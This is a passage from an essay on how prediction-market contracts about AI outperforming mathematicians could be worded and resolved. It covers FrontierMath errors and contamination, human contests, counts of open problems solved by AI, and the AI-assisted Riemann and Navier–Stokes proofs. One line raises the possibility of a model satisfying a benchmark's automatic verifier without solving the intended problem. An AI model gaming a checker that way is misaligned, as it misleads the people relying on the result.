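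By luck, the choice of tier soon became irrelevant, because Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. If the best system had been GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 83.0% on Tier 4, the market's resolution might have depended on which tiers "FrontierMath" meant. Separately, the criteria don't address whether a corrected version is still the benchmark that people bet on.

Accepting any credible report also leaves open who runs the test. In early 2025, OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini, while Epoch measured 11%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better software around the model, more computing, or a different subset of the problems. Epoch's scores also depend on its settings. In November 2025, it let models process ten times as much text per problem because they kept reaching the old limit. When it tested xAI's Grok 4, network errors disrupted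 8 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, and Epoch counted most of these as wrong.

### How people did

Even a perfect score doesn't show that an AI is superhuman unless there is a human score to compare it with. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* announced a contest to provide a human score, to be held on March 30, 2025, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. About forty people took part, all with a PhD or other proof of exceptional ability, such as a very strong competition record. They worked in eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours to answer 23 questions. They could search the internet and write code, but they couldn't use generative AI.

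Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that eight human teams solved an average of 19% of 23 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the best AI on the benchmark, solved 22% (5 questions). Counting every question that at least one team solved raises the human score to 35%, and o4-mini solved none that all eight teams missed. The comparison with the average team is somewhat unfair to the humans, because no team had an expert in each of the four specialist fields. The comparison with the combined score is somewhat unfair to the AI, because it gives people eight attempts to the AI's one.

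The contest also had a higher proportion of hard questions than the full benchmark. Epoch reweighted the results to correct for this, which raised the team average to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. It settled on 30–50% as the most informative range. But the same reweighting gave o4-mini about 37%, nearly double its actual score of 19% on the full benchmark, so it probably inflates the human scores too.

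The time limit matters more than any of this. Five people working for four and a half hours on 23 questions have less than one person-hour for each. Epoch says that a typical problem in the benchmark takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and that the hardest take days. The contest therefore measured what strong mathematicians can do in an afternoon on problems that are often outside their specialties.

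By that standard the 2026 models are far ahead, since 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 beats even the most generous human figure. A contract that compares AI with a team of strong mathematicians given an afternoon could resolve YES on this evidence, but one that compares it with the leading specialist given a week could not, because nobody has run that contest.

### Wrong answer keys

If 5% of the answers in a benchmark's answer key are wrong, an AI that solves every problem will score about 95%, because it will almost never give the same wrong answer as the key. A score well above 95% is suspicious, because the most likely way to match the wrong answers is to have seen them.

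FrontierMath had a much higher error rate. OpenAI noticed more mistakes than it expected, and Epoch AI began an audit in which AI models flagged suspect problems and mathematicians checked them. In May 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that the audit had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released the corrected version on June 12. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

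If every one of those errors had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the first version. The true ceiling was probably higher, since some corrections may have been minor, but a threshold of 85% may still have been impossible for any AI to reach. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated in October 2025 how much of the benchmark the models of the time could solve, but some of the problems that seemed out of reach may have contained errors.

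The errors also distort the trend in scores. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on Tier 4, solving 18 of 48 problems. Epoch later corrected or removed 19 problems in that tier. If the model could not have received credit for any of those 19, it solved around 60% of the problems without errors. Some of the increase from 38% to GPT-5.5's 75% would then come from Epoch's changes. The human contest also used the uncorrected problems, so the teams may have lost points for correct answers.

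Traders knew none of this when they bet on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, which covers the highest score reported by the end of 2026. In May they gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more, and even that may have been too high under the old answer key. The market allows for a new version of the test, but only one "with comparable difficulty". A NO trader could argue that Astra's 97.6% doesn't count because removing problems that nobody could get right made a high score easier to reach, even though the mathematics is as hard as before.

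Benchmark scores can also be corrected after a market expires. On January 23, 2026, Epoch fixed two Tier 4 problems and changed the scores of models it had already tested. A market that expired on December 31, 2025 would have needed a rule for whether to use the score published on that date or the corrected one.

### Problems the AI has seen

An AI that has seen a problem and its solution in training may be remembering instead of reasoning. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, attribute benchmark saturation both to better models and to the likelihood that test problems end up in training data. We can't tell from a score alone how much each cause contributed. The Olympiad avoids most of this problem by setting new questions every year, which is why the traders' argument over the 2024 paper mattered.

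FrontierMath relies on secrecy instead, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to much of it. At the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, with solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch withheld the rest. This makes it possible to check whether a model learned from OpenAI's copy, because such a model should do worse on the part OpenAI can't see.

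GPT-5.4 Pro scored 42% on the held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 52% on the others, but in Tier 4 it scored 55% on the held-out problems and 25% on the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. This comparison gives no good evidence of leakage, but Tier 4 has only 20 held-out problems, so a modest amount could have gone undetected.

### "Every math benchmark"

Read literally, Reeves's market requires AI to max out every mathematics benchmark, which wrong answer keys alone make nearly impossible. If there were forty benchmarks, each with an independent 5% chance of a flaw that made the required score unattainable, a perfect mathematician would pass all forty with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

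In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got one question wrong in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, according to Epoch AI's essay on classic benchmarks. People get it wrong too, and the essay describes it as more or less a trick question. Reeves's rules would excuse a mistake of this kind.

New benchmarks are the bigger obstacle, because their authors look for tasks that models still fail and will build another benchmark if an AI saturates the current one. The same essay calls the old recipe (text-only problems that experts can solve in hours and a program can grade) obsolete and advises benchmark authors to drop at least one of those features. Some of the new tests use pictures or much longer tasks. Epoch's own FrontierMath: Open Problems drops the requirement that any human can solve them. A low score on a test built this way partly results from how its authors chose the tasks.

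Benchmarks are also saturating faster. HLF Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* says that a new benchmark is less and less likely to last a year. It reported that Epoch's team expected FrontierMath to saturate within a year or two. GPT-5.4 Pro then had the best score on the first three tiers, at 50%, but models saturated Tier 4 within months.

Benchmarks that are harder to grade create a different problem for a resolver, because the score itself can be uncertain. First Proof is a series of research-level questions meant to test how useful AI is to mathematicians. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best model correctly answered "six or seven" of the ten questions in the second batch. A market with a threshold of seven would have had no clear resolution.

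New benchmarks keep appearing, so a contract can count only those named when trading opens. But that list will become outdated. A list fixed in early 2024 would have included MATH and GSM8K but not FrontierMath, and an AI could have passed it long before anyone thought the AI was superhuman.

### What the repairs cost

Naming a version has a similar drawback, since it preserves that version's mistakes. A contract tied to the first FrontierMath would still depend on a test with errors in 42% of its problems. But if the contract uses whatever version is current, the benchmark's owner can change the test while people are trading. The best compromise is probably to accept corrections to individual problems until a set date, and to exclude additions and replacements.

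The threshold should be below the likely ceiling, so that a few wrong answer keys can't make a perfect solver fail. But a lower threshold lets weaker systems pass, and on a small test some can pass by luck. On Tier 4's 41 private problems, a 95% threshold allows two misses. An AI with a 90% chance on each problem would pass in about 21% of runs. If its developer ran the test five times and reported the best result, the chance would rise to about 69%. A contract that sets a threshold should therefore also fix the number of runs, or use the average score across runs.

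Private problems protect against memorization, but *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that people who can't see the problems can't tell what a higher score means. It notes that o3-mini did almost as well on the supposedly hardest tier as on the whole set, perhaps because many of those problems needed few ideas. Secrecy is probably also part of the reason the wrong answers went uncorrected for nineteen months, since far fewer people could check them.

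When an independent grader runs the test, the laboratory can't choose its own settings and report its best run. But the grader can test a private model only if the laboratory allows it, as OpenAI did when it gave Epoch early access to GPT-5.4. Reeves's market counts unreleased systems, so strictly requiring an independent grader would let a company block a YES by refusing the test. Graders also vary in how independent they are. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4, though Epoch kept full editorial control and published a score of 2%. The IMO's coordinators are closer to fully independent, but they mark six problems a year, at a level that the best models have now surpassed.

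## Evidence from counts of solved open problems

Unlike benchmarks, open problems have no answer key that could leak into a model's training data or contain errors that cause correct solutions to be marked wrong. They also allow a rough comparison with humans, because mathematicians have already tried to solve them, and an AI that solves one has done better on that problem than everyone who tried before.

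Solving an open problem is stronger evidence of superhuman ability when many mathematicians have tried to solve it. Mathematicians who contributed to a benchmark of open problems estimated how many people had seriously attempted each one, and the estimates in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement range from 2–4 people to 50–100. Solving a problem that only three people have worked on doesn't show that an AI is better than the profession as a whole. Most of the answer may even be in an old paper that those three never read.

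A single solution is evidence about the AI's best achievement, but only weak evidence about its typical or average performance. To measure that, a resolver needs the AI's solve rate, which means counting every problem it attempted, including those it failed to solve.

### Ten solutions without a denominator

Laboratories have an incentive to publish their successes and leave out their failures. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems the model had failed to solve. A month later theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, passed on a rumor that the number of attempts was around 500.

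If the rumor is right, the model solved about 2% of the problems it tried. If it had tried only 20, the rate would have been 50%, and the announcement could have been identical. A contract that counts solutions but not attempts would resolve the same way in both cases. It also favors whoever tries the most problems, so a rich laboratory with a weak model could trigger a YES.

### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

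In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a public collection of papers by an unreleased model, with Lean versions of many proofs and statistics on the problems attempted. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the 722 papers present 372 results out of about 4,000 problems.

Leech and colleagues report that 63% of these results are full solutions, another 27% solve special cases, and about 10% are other kinds of progress. A Lean certificate covers the complete proof for 42% of the results. The same model can therefore have three different success rates on the same day, depending on which results are counted.

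| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 | Contract with a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any full or partial result | 372 | 9.3% | YES |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% | YES |
| A result with a complete Lean certificate | about 156 | 3.9% | NO |

The 5% threshold is 200 problems. The broadest count is well above it. The count of full solutions exceeds it by 34, so the market would resolve NO on that count if a strict judge downgraded 35 of those solutions to partial results.

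A cautious author might require both a full solution and a certificate. The published percentages give only a range for the rate of problems that meet both requirements. If every certificate belongs to a full solution, the rate is 3.9%. But 63% and 42% add up to 105%, so the overlap could be as small as 5% of the results, or about 19 problems, which would make the rate about 0.5%.

The NO in the last row may also be temporary. OpenAI plans to add Lean proofs as it obtains them, and 44 more would bring the total to 200 without any new mathematics. A contract therefore has to specify whether a Lean proof that arrives after expiry can confirm a proof published before expiry.

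Even with a certificate, someone has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. This comparison is easy for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, one of the most celebrated results in the release. The hypothesis restricts where the zeta function, which governs the spacing of prime numbers, can equal zero. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's main library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging. Checking a statement built on pages of new definitions would require a specialist.

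Errors barely change the total. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of the release, and Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error. The error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. By October 10, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics. Even if the three withdrawn papers were three separate results, the broadest rate would fall only from 9.3% to 9.2%.

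The sign error does show that the results aren't independent. The release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof depends on two other new results in the release, so a fatal mistake in either would remove at least two entries from the count. Successes can also share a source. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first responses, Roman Sauer recognized a favorite trick from his own papers in the solutions to problems 207 and 335, which he thought could hardly be further apart. The count records two successes, although the same trick helped with both.

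The rate also depends on which problems the AI receives. Leech and colleagues cite a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. They also find that the October results include 90 of the "top 500" open problems on a list ranked by AI systems, or 18%. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős. These figures cover different models and lists, so none of them is a general rate at which AI solves open problems. OpenAI chose its own 4,000 problems, and if it had added 1,000 that the model couldn't solve, the same model's rate for full solutions would have dropped from 5.9% to 4.7%, which is below the threshold.

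### The hundred most-discussed problems

A laboratory can't bias a list of problems that it didn't choose. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved by mathematicians or AI. It found 32 in the previous six months, more than the total for 1992 through 2025. The earlier record for a whole year was four.

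This compares AI with the entire profession over 34 years, which is a much tougher test than a comparison with a few teams for an afternoon. It supports djbinder's opening claim that AI has become superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. But the total includes proofs by people who relied heavily on AI, and a market on autonomous AI would need to separate those from proofs by AI working alone.

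The study also tests the common suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a program can often search for. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The October release has a similar proportion, with 78 counterexamples among 372 results (21%).

Ranking problems by mentions has the advantage that thousands of authors produced the data without knowing that anyone would bet on it. But it measures attention rather than difficulty or importance. Authors mention some conjectures often because their own theorems assume them, and others because they are easy to explain in an introduction. Problems in larger fields also rise in the ranking because those fields produce more papers.

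Timing can also distort the ranking. A problem solved in 1995 stopped collecting mentions as an open problem, while problems that stayed open collected them for another thirty years. A list based on all mentions to date would therefore omit some older successes and understate how quickly mathematicians solved problems in the past. Anyone writing a contract that uses such a ranking should build it from papers published before trading opens, and should measure the historical pace with rankings built the same way at earlier dates.

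The top 100 are also far from typical. Their 32% rate may be higher than OpenAI's 9.3% mostly because more effort went into eliciting solutions, rather than because famous problems are easier for AI than obscure ones. Many teams and several laboratories have worked on the famous problems, with much more computing. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents on a single famous problem about fluids. By contrast, Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of the 372 results came from one agent and one prompt.

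### A list fixed in advance

In both counts so far, someone chose or ranked the problems after AI had begun solving them, a weakness that a contract could avoid. Epoch AI tried to choose them beforehand with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a separate benchmark from the FrontierMath tiers. It began in early 2026 with a pilot of 14 problems and had 50 by the end of July. Epoch compares it to preregistration, the practice of publishing an experiment's plan before collecting the data, and *About FrontierMath* describes it as "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions to mathematics.

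An editorial board of three mathematicians sorted the problems into tiers by how much a solution would matter, and chose the lower tier when in doubt.

| Tier | What the tier requires |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | The problem is at least ten years old and at least two independent teams have worked on it, but no large research program treats it as a priority |
| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy with this as a typical piece of work, though few people outside the subfield would read it |
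| Major advance | A typical number theorist, for example, would notice a solution in number theory and make time to learn its outline |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any field would want to know about it, and it could be among the best results of the year |

Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed solution. For example, one problem asks for a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular set of symmetries, called the Mathieu group M23. A computer can quickly check whether a polynomial works, but no known search method could find one. Other problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number. For these, the AI submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on large numbers for which nobody knows a construction. Passing is strong evidence that the algorithm works in general, though it isn't a proof.

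With verifiers, the resolver doesn't have to read proofs, but only some kinds of questions can be included. Dan Romik, one of the editors, points out in Epoch AI's commentary that disproving the Riemann hypothesis would suit the format, because a single number could disprove it, but proving it would not. The proof that arrived in November therefore couldn't have increased this count.

Epoch AI retires each problem in the benchmark once anyone solves it, because later models can look up the answer. A resolver therefore gets a log of solved problems instead of a percentage score. By September 16, it was already clear from the log that solutions are hard to attribute.

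On August 11, Epoch marked the M23 problem as solved by humans, because the team that solved it said it was practically impossible to draw a sharp line between its own reasoning and the AI's. The next day, Epoch marked as solved by AI a problem asking for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. An Anthropic researcher had credited three people and Claude, and Epoch called its decision provisional. On September 16, Epoch introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems where AI was instrumental but not autonomous. It moved several problems to that label and advised anyone who needed only two categories to count them as AI solutions.

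Someone who bet in August on how many problems Epoch would mark as "solved by AI" could therefore have won or lost in September because the labels changed. A contract should instead state its own rule on human help and use Epoch's log only as evidence.

The total number of problems also changed. Epoch removed one problem in March because a solution wouldn't merit publication, three in July, and one in September because it had lost confidence that a checkable counterexample exists. Two of the problems removed in July had verifiers that couldn't reliably recognize a correct solution. One of these, the pilot's showcase for the Breakthrough tier, was to find a way to decide whether a knot can be undone by passing the string through itself once. Fixing such defects is good practice for a benchmark, but a contract needs its own copy of the list and a rule for problems that turn out to be defective.

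### Do the problems suit AI?

Epoch published a list of reasons to discount future solutions before there were any. A person may have supplied the main idea, or most of the solution may have been in an overlooked paper. A company might use a month of supercomputer time on a search that needed little insight, or a model might satisfy the verifier without solving the problem its author intended. AI may also be unusually good at problems with checkable answers, which is a reason to discount the whole benchmark. A contract could copy this list almost unchanged, which would stop traders holding NO from inventing new excuses later.

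Romik expected the last of these to matter. In July 2026 he predicted that, for at least a year, AI's breakthrough proofs would be fairly short and would mostly find counterexamples or rare objects. The October release contradicted this prediction within three months. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is 199 pages long, and four-fifths of the 372 results aren't counterexamples.

A narrower version of the objection still holds. Every list of open problems consists of questions that someone has already stated, so a count of solved problems doesn't measure whether an AI can invent a theory or ask a good question. Thomas Bloom, another of the editors, thinks an AI that solved the whole benchmark would be at or beyond the research frontier in many areas for a certain type of question, but wouldn't be superhuman in every aspect of research. This objection matters a great deal for Litt's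 market, which isn't limited to solving problems, but it doesn't apply to Reeves's.

### Unequal and partial results

A count gives every result one point, but the results differ enormously. Leech and colleagues judge at least three results in the October release worthy of a Fields Medal. Another result is an algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, that improves on the standard running time by too little to notice in practice. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) doesn't expect anyone to use it soon, but he thinks critics who dwell on this misunderstand mathematical progress. He expects practical value to come later, if people understand the new ideas and apply them elsewhere.

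One remedy is to give harder problems more points, but then the outcome depends on weights that nobody can defend. If a breakthrough counts as much as 30 moderately interesting problems, an AI that solves one breakthrough loses to an AI that solves 40 of the easier problems. If it counts as much as 50, the order reverses. A contract could avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each tier, such as ten solid results and two major advances. Epoch similarly recommends interpreting its benchmark by stating which tiers AI has reached.

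The tiers are forecasts. Bloom notes that the importance of a solution can take years or decades to become clear, and that mathematicians have often misjudged a problem's difficulty until someone found a simple proof. But a market has to resolve by a set date, and tiers assigned before anyone knew which problems AI would solve are at least free of hindsight.

Partial results are harder to count, because the same theorem can be partial or complete depending on the question. Mathematicians had long hoped to prove that the zeros of the zeta function stay out of some strip of fixed width, and OpenAI's model proved it. That theorem was only partial progress toward the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the relevant zeros lie on one line. A proof of the full hypothesis followed six weeks later, and it implies the earlier theorem. Counting both results gives two points for work on one question,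 but it would be odd to give none for the earlier theorem, which the number theorist Frank Calegari says nobody imagined proving without the full hypothesis.

The contract can avoid the argument by listing exact statements. A listed statement counts as a point if someone proves or disproves it, and partial progress does not count. This undercounts what AI has done, but traders know that in advance and can allow for it in the price.

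### Problems without an answer

Some statements can't be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, which is about the sizes of infinite sets. Kurt Gödel showed in 1940 that the axioms can't disprove it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they can't prove it.

OpenAI's theorem about solutions in fractions implies that there are many more. If a computer could list a set of true axioms that proved an equation had no solution whenever it had none, the computer could settle every equation by searching for a solution and for a proof that none exists at the same time, because one search would always succeed. The theorem rules out such a procedure, so for any set of true axioms a computer can list, some equations have no solution but the axioms can't prove it.

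If an AI proves that a statement is independent of the axioms, a contract should count that as a solution, because no one can give a better answer. If a statement is independent but nobody can prove it, the problem stays in the total and is never solved. This lowers the solve rates of both people and machines, so it has little effect on a comparison between them, but it can make an absolute threshold impossible to reach.

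A benchmark with verifiers is more likely to fail for a more ordinary reason, which is that the object a problem asks for may not exist or may be too large for the program to check. In the same benchmark's FAQ, Epoch AI estimates that the share of such problems is very likely at least 10% and probably under 40%. On that estimate, between 30 and 45 of 50 problems are solvable, so no AI could pass a threshold of 95%. A threshold of 50% would require 25 solutions, or between 56% and 83% of the solvable problems. Epoch reduces this difficulty by giving AI credit for a proof that the object doesn't exist, once mathematicians accept the proof. Litt, the third editor, still expects that nobody will ever know when the benchmark is saturated.

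### Results that would have come anyway

Mathematicians solved open problems before AI could, and some of the recently solved ones may already have been close to a solution. OpenAI's researchers heard rumors that two of the seven Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and on September 1 the company began using its model to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A week later it announced a proof that the equations can develop a singularity, a point where they break down, and a dispute over credit followed.

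That same week Willison quoted a warning from Terence Tao that even a rumor of someone's work can now trigger "a massive amount of AI-powered effort to flatten it". If a laboratory chooses problems by following such rumors, the count of problems solved by AI will include results that people would have reached soon afterward. Solving a problem a month before people would have is a real achievement, but it is weak evidence that AI can solve problems that people can't.

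People resolved fewer than 32 problems in 34 years, which is less than half a problem in an average six months. Even at their record pace of four a year, they would have resolved only two of djbinder's top 100 in six months. Resolving all 32 in that time would have required sixteen times the record pace. The objection that people might have solved the problems anyway therefore hardly matters for a count this large, though it can be decisive for a contract about one theorem.

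### A shrinking stock of problems

Tao worries more broadly that AI is mining the supply of good, fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". In *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary*, Saunders (2026) reports a September declaration in which twenty-five Fields medalists argue that AI laboratories are optimizing for the wrong thing. He also relays a commentator's argument that nobody can promise a first-year doctoral student an original result anymore, because machines will find it first.

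The rate at which an AI solves open problems can fall even if the AI gets no worse, because solved problems leave the list and those that remain are harder on average. Suppose a list has 100 easy problems, each of which an AI has a 90% chance of solving, and 900 hard ones, each with a 1% chance. The AI solves about 99 of the 1,000, a rate of 9.9%. If it then tries the remaining 901 with the same chances, it solves about 18, a rate of 2%. A trader who saw the two rates might think that progress had stalled, and a contract with a 5% threshold would resolve YES on the first run and NO on the second.

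People will add new problems to the list, since solving one usually suggests a harder variant. But they will write them knowing what AI can do, and will probably leave out anything a model could answer in an afternoon. Tao also expects researchers to stop sharing their most promising directions. If they do, public lists will lose some of their best entries. The solve rates for 2026 and 2028 would then cover different kinds of problems. A contract that compares them should include some of the original problems in both rates, counting any solved in the meantime as solved.

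If AI solves the problems that people would have solved next, the number that people solve without it will also fall, even if mathematicians are as good as ever. A contract that compares AI's count with the human count for the same year would then be more likely to resolve YES for a reason unrelated to ability. Using the human record from before 2026 avoids this, but that baseline stays fixed even if mathematicians improve.

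## Evidence from one famous theorem: the Riemann hypothesis

Many markets avoid the vague claim by resolving on a single problem so famous that solving it would impress almost anyone. For AI, the obvious choice was the Riemann hypothesis. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) recalls that the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in 2024 that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove it.

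Bernhard Riemann hypothesized in 1859 that all the relevant zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that, if this is true, mathematicians have the best possible limit on how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

### Seventeen million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had found a proof. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, with no paper to explain it. According to his note, Claude's version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages and was too unreadable to post. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge admitted three days later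 that the page count was a joke. The draft is about 60,000 pages long.

The people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof on November 21. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies four criteria from a November 12 blog post, published eight days before the announcement. The formal statement must correctly express the Riemann hypothesis, the code must compile, it must prove that exact statement, and the proof must be valid.

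Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in Mathlib, which experts had vetted. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, as long as the usual foundations of mathematics are sound. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems, which found no errors.

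A resolver has very strong evidence that the theorem is true, and criteria that leave very little room for hindsight. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a second Lean proof. It has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and passed the same kinds of checks. But people still don't have a complete proof they can read. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't fully prove.

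### One proof, five wordings

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. On December 4, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) described the proof as "found and formally verified" but didn't award the prize. It predicted that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous, and it defended the unhurried pace of the institute's evaluations.

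The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets the pace for recognizing a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. A qualifying outlet, normally a refereed journal, must first publish the solution. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the result. Clay can judge acceptance by the number and quality of articles, conferences and awards related to the solution. It then decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people to examine the proof in detail. Clay keeps its deliberations secret for fifty years and doesn't explain its decisions to the people whose work it evaluates.

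Even if a journal published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the last day of 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute couldn't award the prize before the end of December 2028. A market on the award that expires before then will resolve NO no matter how good AI is at mathematics.

Five common wordings therefore give different results for the same proof.

| Wording | Status on December 4, 2026 | Reason |
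|---|---|---|
| "Proved" | YES | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof |
| "Proved by AI" | Disputed | Alpöge and Claude worked together |
| "By an AI operating independently" | NO | Alpöge guided the work |
| "Published in a peer-reviewed journal" | Not yet | Alpöge hasn't released a paper |
| "Prize awarded" | Not before late 2028 | Clay's two-year wait hasn't started |

Even a contract that names Clay as its source can change meaning during trading. The prize rules require general acceptance but don't mention understanding. In December, Clay, which has sole authority to interpret the rules, said acceptance "flows from understanding". A trader who bought YES expecting a machine-checked proof to be accepted quickly may have to wait until mathematicians can explain it.

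### The Millennium markets

The answer to Metaculus question 4923, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), depends on the word "next". The question opened in August 2020, and in November 2025 its 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance of YES. If "solved" means proved, the Riemann proof came too late to count, because OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes proof ten weeks earlier, on September 8. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) credits that proof to an internal AI system and provides written and Lean versions. On a plain reading of the question's title, that makes the answer YES.

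If "solved" means that Clay has awarded the prize, the next problem solved will be the first to get through Clay's process. This could still be the Riemann hypothesis, although Navier–Stokes has the advantage of a written proof that a journal can referee. Question 4923 closes at the end of 2029, but Metaculus scheduled its resolution for the end of 2034, which leaves time for Clay to decide.

Question 28536, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), is much stricter. The AI must work independently, and a peer-reviewed journal must publish its proof. The Riemann proof fails the independence requirement, and Alpöge hasn't released a paper for a journal to publish. The Navier–Stokes proof has a better chance of qualifying, but a journal would have to accept it and the resolver would have to agree that OpenAI's system worked independently.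 Under the title's wording, a proof that a problem is undecidable would also count, so the question could resolve without an AI proving or disproving the conjecture. In November 2025, its 20 forecasters gave a median date of June 2035, with at least a 25% chance of a date before 2030. The question stays open until 2070.

The title of Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* doesn't mention AI. The question stood at 58% in January 2025. The Navier–Stokes proof is enough for a YES if the resolver accepts the Lean check. If the resolver requires a prize, the answer must be NO, because Clay's two-year wait already rules out an award before 2028.

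A Manifold market, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, accepts either a peer-reviewed paper or "an officially accepted Clay Institute submission". But Clay's rules don't allow direct submissions, so a journal is probably the only route. The market then resolves to the year the paper first became public, even as a preprint. Traders who bet on 2026 will win in 2028 if a journal publishes the Navier–Stokes proof that year. The Riemann proof might count for a later year, because whoever resolves the market could decide that 17 million lines of code aren't a paper.

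### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

Most of the evidence on who did what comes from Alpöge's letter, which Mowshowitz quotes. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. One example he gives is Claude's suggestion about how many times to repeat a certain transformation, which he expected to astonish other mathematicians.

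Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that AI didn't solve the problem alone and that current AI couldn't have. The letter supports his first claim, but the second is harder to judge. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked, though it had found a new partial result. However, AI was improving quickly, and Alpöge begins his timeline of the proof with a result that OpenAI's model produced in October. Part of the starting point he gave Claude therefore came from another AI.

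A resolver has to rely on Alpöge's account. He works for Anthropic, which gives him a reason to praise Claude, but as a mathematician he has an even stronger reason to take credit for the most famous proof in his field. The full record of what he typed would help, and a contract on autonomous AI could require the laboratory to publish it.

The resolver would still have to decide which human contributions are allowed. The Manifold market's rules let people set up the AI and check formatting but not add "new logical steps or insights". Guiding Claude to the right setting looks like an insight, so the Riemann proof probably doesn't qualify. A YES trader could reply that choosing the setting isn't a step in the proof. Rerunning the AI without Alpöge's hints wouldn't settle the argument, because any model trained after November may have seen the answer.

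A contract could instead rely on how other people assign credit, but those people disagree. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits the Navier–Stokes proof to AI in its headline and to "mathematicians at OpenAI" in the summary below. The Lean and Mathlib communities called the Riemann proof Alpöge's and congratulated only him, while TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes the problem as solved "with AI". A market that accepts "credible media reports" could resolve either way, depending on which description the resolver uses.

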